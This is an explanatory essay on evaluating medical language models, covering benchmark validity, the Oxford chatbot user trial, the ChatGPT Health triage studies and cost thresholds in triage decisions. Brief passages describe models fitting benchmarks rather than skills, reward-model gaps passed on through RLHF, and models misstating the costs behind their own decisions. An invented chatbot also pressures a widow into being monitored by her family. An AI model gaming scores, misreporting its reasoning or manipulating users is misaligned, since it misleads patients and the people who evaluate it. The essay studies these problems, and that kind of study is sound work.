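# Testing AI systems for what people value: benchmarks, user-centred evaluation and health AI

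## What a benchmark score says and what "human values" means in evaluation

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and holds conversations. Developers and researchers compare LLMs mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the share of correct answers. The most familiar medical benchmark is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take before they can practise in the US. The best models now answer about 96% of MedQA questions correctly. It is less clear what that score is evidence of, because a benchmark usually measures only one of several separate achievements: knowing medicine, giving answers people like, leaving people healthier and respecting what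 they care about.

### A concept, a task and a metric

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a concept of interest. For MedQA, the concept is medical knowledge, and the task is to read a vignette (a short written patient case) and pick one of several answers. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reproduces a typical question on its *MedQA* results page. A 27-year-old woman has a mutation in a chloride transporter and a history of chronic bronchitis. Which complication of a vitamin deficiency is most likely? To answer, one has to recognise cystic fibrosis, recall that it impairs the absorption of fat-soluble vitamins, including vitamin K, and choose the option about slow blood clotting. Under the metric in Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a version with 1,000 questions, an answer scores 1 if it matches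 the key and 0 otherwise.

The answer key itself may be unreliable. *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine* (Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 300 of MedQA's 12,723 questions come from the exam company's own tutorial materials. The rest come from commercial websites, with no details of who wrote them or how anyone checked the answers.

### What an accuracy of 90% means

Suppose a model matches the answer key on 900 of 1,000 questions. By itself, that score describes only the model's performance on those questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for using it to estimate how the model would do on new questions of the same kind: the test questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are drawn independently from one population; and there are enough of them. The estimate then has a standard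 error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under one percentage point, and a 95% interval from about 88% to 92%.

So the score supports the claim that the model would agree with the key on roughly nine in ten further questions like these. A larger conclusion, such as that the model reasons like a physician, also depends on assumptions that need evidence of their own. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this logic as M ∧ A → I, where the measurement (M) and the assumptions (A) together imply the inference (I).

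MedQA may not meet the condition of independence, because its questions have been public since 2020 and developers may have trained on them. Spain's residency entrance exam is a cleaner test, because the health ministry publishes it only after candidates have sat it. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the exam two days after its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 199 of 200 questions right, against 194 for a panel of exam tutors and 131 for the average candidate. Healthcademia, whose own chatbot was in the comparison and scored 171, paid for the study. Memorised questions can hardly explain GPT-5.2's score. But models often did well on the image questions even when the researchers withheld the image, so part of the score may come from cues in the text and the answer options. The researchers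 do not treat the score as evidence of clinical competence.

Accuracy also doesn't show which answers were wrong. A model that misses rare vitamin disorders and a model that misses heart attacks can both score 90%. When one answer is much more common than the other, even a useless system can have high accuracy. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always answers "negative" for a condition that appears in 5% of clinical notes. The model is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

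### Why benchmarks took over

In 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers failed to meet goals like this for years, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded much of the work, wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the 1980s it adopted an approach to benchmarking that became known as the common task framework: public training data, a shared problem, and a referee who scores every entrant on data the entrants have not seen. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers who had been updating their results twice a year could then test an idea every hour.

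Benchmarks still appeal mostly because they are cheap and repeatable and make results comparable. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), of the US Food and Drug Administration, write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that benchmarks allow head-to-head comparison on the same data at scale. The medical AI researcher Jin points out that a multiple-choice test can be marked without a clinician. Medical exams were also readily available. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji calls them the lowest-hanging fruit. Habit and incentives also contributed. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists record scores as a key factor in peer review.

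### Validity, reliability and proxy outcomes

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure intelligence or depression directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats an LLM's capabilities as quantities that researchers can only infer. A valid test of medical knowledge should agree with other tests of medical knowledge, should not simply track some unrelated skill, and should predict how well a model performs where the knowledge is needed.

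In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction by matching MedQA questions to hospital records involving the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the real cases. The models were old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems, but the same procedure can be used to test them.

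Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement, or another panel of raters, would give the same result. Marking a multiple-choice test is almost perfectly reliable, because any two people with the key reach the same total, but a model's answers can change from one run to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models simple questions in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 85.8%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The actual average was much higher, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. A user who asks one of those questions will get a correct answer much less often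 than the headline accuracy suggests.

A proxy outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. A licensing exam, for example, is a proxy for readiness to treat patients. The exam has been refined over decades for human candidates, who also have years of supervised training that it does not test. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it serves the same purpose for an LLM. McKinney and colleagues describe a related trade-off in clinical trials, between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the LLM and outcomes that matter more clinically, such as deaths, but that many other things influence.

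### Correct, preferred, beneficial, and in line with a person's values

People often use "performance" or "quality" to mean any of four things: correct answers, answers that people prefer, outcomes that are good for people, or agreement with people's values. These can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A 79-year-old widow who lives alone has slept badly for months and asks four chatbots for help.

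Chatbot A explains cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which guidelines recommend as the first treatment, in full clinical detail. An examiner would give the explanation top marks, but the user finds it daunting and does nothing.

Chatbot B gives a brief, warm reply that suggests an over-the-counter antihistamine. She rates this reply the best of the four, although at her age such pills raise the risk of confusion and falls.

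Chatbot C gives a less precise account of the therapy but persuades the widow to send her daughter a sleep report every morning. The daughter nags, the widow keeps to the programme, and three months later she sleeps better than she would have with any of the other chatbots. She also resents the arrangement, because she most wanted to manage without her family watching.

Chatbot D asks what matters to her before it suggests anything, then offers two small changes she can make by herself. She sleeps somewhat better than before, but less well than with C. On reflection, she would choose D again.

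An exam ranks A first, a poll of users ranks B first, and a trial that measures sleep ranks C first. Only a measure built on the patient's own priorities ranks D first. In evaluation, human values are what the affected people want protected or advanced (safety, dignity, fairness, autonomy, being understood) and how they rank these when they conflict. The ranking is the hard part because it differs between people. Another patient might trade privacy for sleep, and C would be right for them. User-centred assessment takes its tasks, criteria or outcomes from the people who use a system or are affected by it. Asking for star ratings is one form of it, but a weak one if it records only first impressions, on which B does best.

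Correct advice can also fail to produce good results in real clinics. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient encounters in Kenyan primary care, where an LLM advised the clinicians. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. The clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and when they did act, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. A test of the model alone would have measured its agreement with the guidelines but not how clinicians used its advice.

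### Goodhart's law and the link to alignment

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A system's score can be written as S = V + E, where V is what people care about and E is everything else that affects the score, such as familiarity with the question format, leaked test items or a confident tone. If V and E are independent across systems, normally distributed and equally variable, a system that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in V. The top score therefore overstates, on average, how good that system is. Optimising for the score makes this worse, because a developer can now raise E directly, and E is often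 easier to raise than V. If raising E lowers V, the score can rise while V falls, for example when a reassuring tone replaces a warning.

All of this can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues argue that when many teams try to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark cut the scores of 51 models by 39% on average, which suggests that the models had learned the test more than the skill. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also cites work in which models excel on benchmarks but underperform in practice.

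This makes evaluation part of the problem of aligning AI with human values, which means getting systems to act on what people want protected or advanced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and they use its predictions to train the first model further. The evaluation becomes the training objective, so any gap between what raters reward and what they value carries over into the system's behaviour. Training on the widow's ratings would make a system behave more like chatbot B.

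### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers think that better design can repair benchmarks. Bean and colleagues want benchmark makers to define the concept they are measuring, test only that concept, and justify the link between the concept and the test. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own patient records and publish the results, so that benchmarks themselves can be ranked on a leaderboard. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) scores medical benchmarks from 0 to 2 on whether their makers offer evidence that results correspond to clinical performance. These approaches would keep testing cheap for developers, but someone would still have to validate the benchmarks, and do so again as drugs, patients and models change.

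Raji and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can be fully repaired. They compare a "general" benchmark to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Any dataset, they argue, is finite and comes from a particular context, so it cannot represent ability in general. They accept that benchmarks are useful for narrow, practical tasks but object to the claims people base on them. McKinney and colleagues take a similar approach in practice, placing tests of capability before tests in the clinic and rejecting the search for a single universal metric.

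A more demanding approach starts evaluation with users and communities. In the Science News interview, Raji recommends asking practitioners how they actually work, collecting real interactions with the system, and finding out what people appreciate or struggle with. Raji and coauthors also object that exams reflect what physicians know and leave out nurses and other staff. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers cannot embed a model in a health system, and that a simulated conversation is also a constructed test.

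These camps could probably agree on how to test knowledge of drug doses, because an answer key exists and experts can improve it. They disagree on how to test values. No answer key records that the widow ranks privacy above sleep, and redesigning a benchmark won't add this unless somebody asks her or people like her. The case for starting from users is therefore stronger when measuring what patients care about, and benchmarks can quickly filter out systems that lack medical knowledge.

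The work then has a natural order. Evaluators first look at how high-scoring systems fail in use, as in a trial where members of the public did no better with capable chatbots than without them. Next they choose whose values and which outcomes to test, and check whether an existing benchmark already measures them; Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. If several metrics remain, evaluators have to combine them without hiding the trade-offs. They can then ask users what they prefer, collect human ratings that a second panel would reproduce, and use AI graders and simulated patients, which need checks of their own. Tests with real users, in clinics and after release, come last because they cost the most, and only they can show whether people end up better off.

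## Why systems that score well can fail the people who use them

A chatbot that has the right diagnosis still has to communicate it to the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, run from the University of Oxford. People who used a chatbot did no better than people who looked things up for themselves, and on one of the two tasks they did worse.

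### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about situations that come up at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each vignette until they agreed on the right disposition, or where to seek care. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each vignette might describe. The vignettes also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so that participants had to work out what mattered, as a patient would.

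The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different LLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a disposition and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one of them was on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 responses.

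### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the full vignettes to the models with no participant involved, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of these runs. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one 66% to 73% of the time, and participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

| Share containing a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
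|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Of the three models, Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't reliably rank the models. Still, a hospital that chose a model using the top row would have learned very little about the results in the bottom row.

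Much of the early loss came from information that participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones vignette never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

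The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, it focused too much on a stray term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, the model gave a participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming pair of transcripts, which involves a bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues rightly present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, and a doctor would have asked the first participant about it.

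The later loss happened when participants chose which conditions to list. An average conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants listed 1.33. Listing fewer conditions explains part of the fall. Someone choosing that many at random would keep any given suggestion about 60% of the time, which would bring the middle row's average down from 69% to about 41%. Participants chose only slightly better than chance. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models had suggested. Some said they had chosen based on how confident the AI seemed. One withheld symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them afterwards.

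The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

The fall from 95% to 34% applies only to naming conditions. For dispositions, the decisions that determine what care a person gets, the drop was about 12 points. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of runs, and participants in each chatbot group did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Much of the problem was therefore that the models were not very good at choosing dispositions. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

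The GPT-4o group was nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, so the system would have looked successful in a satisfaction survey.

### What exam questions predicted

Bean and colleagues also tested the same three models on 236 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, that mentioned the conditions in the trial's vignettes. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy on conditions in all 30 pairings of model and vignette, and higher than their accuracy on dispositions in 26 of the 30. In several pairings, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

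A lower score with users is unsurprising, since the tasks differ. The more important finding is that doing well on a topic in the exam did not reliably mean a model helped people with that topic. The evidence for this is thin, because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten the brain bleed. A single question could therefore move a topic's score by 10 to 17 points, and that much noise can hide a real correlation. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, but the results predicted those of the human participants poorly.

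### Splitting the 61-point gap

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use the Oxford data to try to work out how much of the fall from 95% to 34% a better benchmark could have revealed in advance. They sort the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. A task assumption is that the test's questions and conversations resemble those in real use. An outcome assumption is that scores on the test track what happens to people afterwards.

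An evaluator can test a task assumption using conversations alone, by collecting real ones and checking whether their prompts and responses follow the same distribution as the benchmark's. Testing an outcome assumption requires observing what people do next or what happens to them. For example, a clinic trial by Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers liked an LLM's advice but did not get better at deciding which patients to test.

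Raman and colleagues write the gap between performance in deployment (R_D) and on the benchmark (R_B) as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption *a*:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Raman and colleagues then relax the assumptions one at a time. Accuracy is 95% with vignettes written by doctors, 83% with single messages written by patients, and 64% with full conversations. It falls to 34% when a person has to make the decision. The first two drops, 31 points in total, come from task assumptions, and the last 30 points come from outcome assumptions. They conclude that changes to benchmarks can close only about half of the gap. In a plain-language version, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis for a patient who dismisses the advice.

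The two middle figures call for some caution because the details of sampling and scoring are in the paper's code, not its text. The 83% comes from single messages in patients' own words, and the 64% from exchanges over several turns. In the Oxford trial itself, the rates at which a relevant condition came up in conversation average 68.6%. Using that figure instead of 64% changes the split to roughly 26 points for task assumptions and 35 for outcome assumptions.

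The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator had moved to full conversations first but kept the doctors' wording, accuracy might have fallen only to 90%, because a complete description leaves little to ask about. Switching to patients' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. In that order, the two changes would lower accuracy by 5 and 26 points instead of 19 and 12. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the total for the task assumptions is 31 points whichever comes first.

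That total holds only if both task steps come before the outcome step. In that order, people ended up with a correct answer about 53% as often as the model offered one (34 out of 64). If the same rate applied when people read the model's answer to a complete vignette, accuracy would first fall from 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points. Patients' wording and real conversation would account for only the remaining 16 points, so better benchmarks could close about a quarter of the gap.

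The exercise can still be useful. Raman and colleagues offer it as a rough way to rank assumptions, alongside documentation that states them and an evaluation that tests them in stages, and they warn that the numbers may not generalise. Both orders support the main point, that a benchmark containing only conversations cannot measure how many people will act on good advice. But "half" should not be quoted as a finding, and even the 34% measures only whether someone playing a patient could name a condition, not a health outcome.

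### Would newer models or real patients change the result?

Data collection ended in October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and think newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks. They are unsure whether those gains will help real users or only make the gap between benchmark scores and users' results more obvious.

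Their reply is more convincing for conditions than for dispositions. The models alone already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. Users needed a model that asked about the missing symptom and then made clear which of its suggestions to take seriously. A newer model may do that better, but an exam score is no evidence that it does. The disposition results are the part of the trial most likely to be out of date, because the 2024 models alone got almost half of the dispositions wrong, and a model that is right more often could well improve its users' answers too.

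The participants were also acting. They were paid £2.25, and they had no pain and no health of their own at stake. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts instead of reading it in a description, and has a strong reason to keep answering questions. But real patients may be frightened, confused or inclined to play down their symptoms, and they have no written summary to work from. It is therefore hard to say which way the role-play biased the result. The researchers used it to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they propose more realistic tests once models succeed in this one.

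Practice might also help. Each participant worked through at most two vignettes, so the trial did not measure the effects of months of use, when people may have learned what to tell a chatbot. Expertise alone does not seem to be enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which an LLM improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

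These objections limit what can be concluded from the trial about chatbots in late 2026, but the exam score is still not evidence of benefit. Showing benefit would take a trial in which people using a current model did better than a control group.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing whether it sent people to the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 cases, each in two versions, one with measurements such as lab results and one without. The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether the vignette included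 a remark that might sway the assessment, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Each response had to end in one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), with C meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

ChatGPT Health undertriaged, or rated a case as less urgent than it was, in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, which was the figure that made the news. It also overtriaged, or rated a case as more urgent than it was, in 64.8% of its responses to cases where staying at home would have been fine. When it had no measurements to go on, the overtriage rate for these cases was 95%.

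The emergency figure comes from only 64 responses to four vignettes covering two conditions. The system undertriaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32. In a later run with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it chose the emergency room all 128 times. The researchers conclude that it identifies textbook emergencies but misses ones that are still developing. In the asthma case, it listed warning signs in its explanations but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

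ChatGPT Health is also meant to show a crisis-line alert when a user may be suicidal. For one patient who had identified a method, the alert appeared in all 16 responses when the message left out lab results and in none of the 16 when it included them. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The full counts look more erratic than inverted, which is still bad for a safety feature. Alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 where the patient had not.

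OpenAI rejected the test's design. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI has an interest in defending its product, but the journal's reviewers raised similar points. One noted that real users write long, disorganised messages. Another wanted the system to answer freely, and later observed that the 16 variants had barely changed the results, so the model had not really faced 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes gave the system clean, complete information, so its error rate with real patients was unlikely to be lower.

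Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) partly tested that reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six leading models the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats. The facts stayed the same, but the wording of the message and the form of the answer changed.

| Format | Acceptable urgency, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
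|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between the first row and the third, but undertriage of the emergencies tripled. Every free answer counted as undertriage there was a C. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. Two AI graders, told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, mostly scored this advice as C. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they always chose D.

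It is debatable whether that advice misses an emergency. A patient who follows it to the end gets to hospital, but one who stops reading at "be seen today" might wait until the afternoon. The physician who audited a sample of the answers considered this kind of advice safe, and also disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency room, as the benchmark's answer key had it. This is one doctor's opinion against that of the three who set the key, but it shows that part of the error rate comes from disagreement about the correct answers.

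Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. It had undertriaged one of the four basic emergency vignettes, so their 16.7% should be compared with 25%, not 51.6%. The models also gave a new answer in each format, so the researchers cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. They have withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

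The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and the claim that real use could only be worse remains unproven. The asthma result is more reliable, since the version without measurements got mostly C answers in every format, but whether C was wrong is disputed. All four formats also assume, unrealistically, that the patient sends one complete message and the exchange ends there. Yet in 60% of the free answers to patient-style messages, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

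### Questions that patients cannot yet ask

Even a test with follow-up questions usually begins with a case that has already been organised. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this skips the hardest part, which is turning a patient's complaint into a problem a clinician could act on. Patients often describe their complaint vaguely or are wrong about its cause. The paper calls the distance between the complaint and the actionable problem the preformulation gap. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

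One example opens with a misspelled message about throwing up and maybe having food poisoning. Over the next three messages, the patient mentions having a "sugar problem", skipping an injection because of not eating, breathing strangely and planning to go to sleep. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, but the patient doesn't know that diabetes is the important fact, so it doesn't come first as it would in an exam question.

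Hua and colleagues wrote four such scripts and ran them in July 2026 on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With the vomiting patient, none of the three asked about chronic illness or regular medication. When the script opened with "chest hurt", all three instead began with emergency warning signs and questions. The models seem to start cautiously only when the opening sounds alarming. Once the patient revealed the dangerous facts, the models identified the risk and gave more urgent advice, so they did not lack the medical knowledge.

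With a short instruction to ask first and advise later, the model no longer gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a question in any of its 12 first replies. But it did not always ask the right questions. In further runs, another LLM played the vomiting patient and revealed only what the model asked about. Diabetes came up before a scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

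These numbers are far too small to show how often deployed chatbots fail. Hua and colleagues wrote and scored the cases themselves and ran each script once per model and condition. They included no human clinicians for comparison and no patients whose complaint really was harmless. Most of the final advice was cautious. Still, the runs show that models from 2026 can fail to ask the decisive question, much as GPT-4o did with the headache in the Oxford trial. Hua and colleagues want benchmarks to start from real patient messages and to score separately whether a model asks for the facts that matter, corrects a dangerous plan and directs the patient to the right level of care.

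## Deciding whose values and which outcomes to test

Before a test can score whether a model sends patients to the right level of care, someone has to decide which level is right. Doctors disagreed about this for the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test. They may have disagreed partly about the medical facts and partly about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Medical knowledge alone can't settle the second question.

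Evaluators start by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, who else it affects and which outcomes each group cares about. "A health chatbot" is too vague a description, but "helping adults at home decide at night whether to go to the emergency department" is specific enough to identify the people involved: the patient, the relative who would drive, the emergency staff, the people already in the waiting room and whoever pays for the visit. The patient wants treatment in time but may worry about the bill, while the staff want to keep beds free for people who are sicker.

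*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the people involved want different things. A 14-year-old boy is short, with a borderline growth hormone result and no known cause. Two years of daily hormone injections might add a couple of centimetres, or nothing. The boy may think even a chance of 2 cm is worth it. His doctor weighs rare side effects against a small gain, and the insurer and the drug maker may each disagree with both of them. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to take the view of the doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn, to show how far instructions can steer a model. Anyone who scores the model's answer as right or wrong has picked one of these points of view, perhaps without noticing.

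### Why accuracy cannot settle a value question

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of an illness that needs hospital care. Sending the patient to hospital is a mistake if they are well, and the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the patient at home is a mistake if they are ill, and its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Hospital is the better choice when the expected cost of staying at home is higher, which happens when

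p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A patient with a 10% risk therefore goes to hospital under the 19-to-1 ratio and stays at home under the 4-to-1 ratio, although everyone agrees about the risk.

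The rule can also be used in reverse, to find out what someone values. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, which means the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The right threshold differs between patients. A man with school-age children may want to catch any cancer early, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want a biopsy only if his risk is high.

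Vickers and colleagues also give figures for a hypothetical test that finds 40% of dangerous cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The table shows what happens to 1,000 men, one in ten of whom has such a cancer, if doctors biopsy only those who test positive and if they biopsy everyone. The last two rows give the total harm, measured in unnecessary biopsies.

| Per 1,000 men | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy everyone |
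|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 60 | 0 |
| Unnecessary biopsies | 90 | 900 |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 10% |
| Total harm if a miss counts 4 times | 330 | 900 |
| Total harm if a miss counts 19 times | 1,230 | 900 |

With a ratio of 19, the policy that is right 10% of the time beats the one that is right 85% of the time. Both ratios fall within the range that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable for this biopsy. So an evaluator who picks the more accurate option has in effect decided how bad a missed cancer is.

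### The priorities in models' decisions

A language model that gives triage advice also trades misses against false alarms, whether or not its instructions specify how. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off using the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. The researchers asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They compared the two answers across many cases to find the relative weight on misses and false alarms that best fits each model's behaviour.

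On the 576 cases with a clear answer, the models distinguished emergencies well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being one than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had missed just over half of the emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Stronger models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm. It caught about 50% more emergencies, with no more false alarms.

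They conclude that much of the undertriage came from an unstated preference against referring people, not from a lack of medical knowledge. The experiment with GPT-5-mini supports this, but it relies on the same four emergency vignettes. However, judged against their own probability estimates, the models' default decisions all gave more weight to misses than to false alarms. The models may have missed emergencies because those estimates were too low, since most of the models were poorly calibrated.

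Telling a model which cost ratio to use does not always work. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models hardly moved when they ran without reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave four older open-weight models 768 patient records from a diabetes dataset, with 11 cost ratios and three ways of phrasing them. The decisions shifted the right way as either cost rose in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Asking a model what ratio it uses is also unreliable, because an earlier study by Yamin and others, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), found that models often misstate the costs implied by their own decisions.

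Many clinical conflicts involve more than two kinds of error. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 dilemmas that set four principles of medical ethics against one another: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. In one, detaining a psychiatric patient would protect them but override their wishes. An LLM drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered once.

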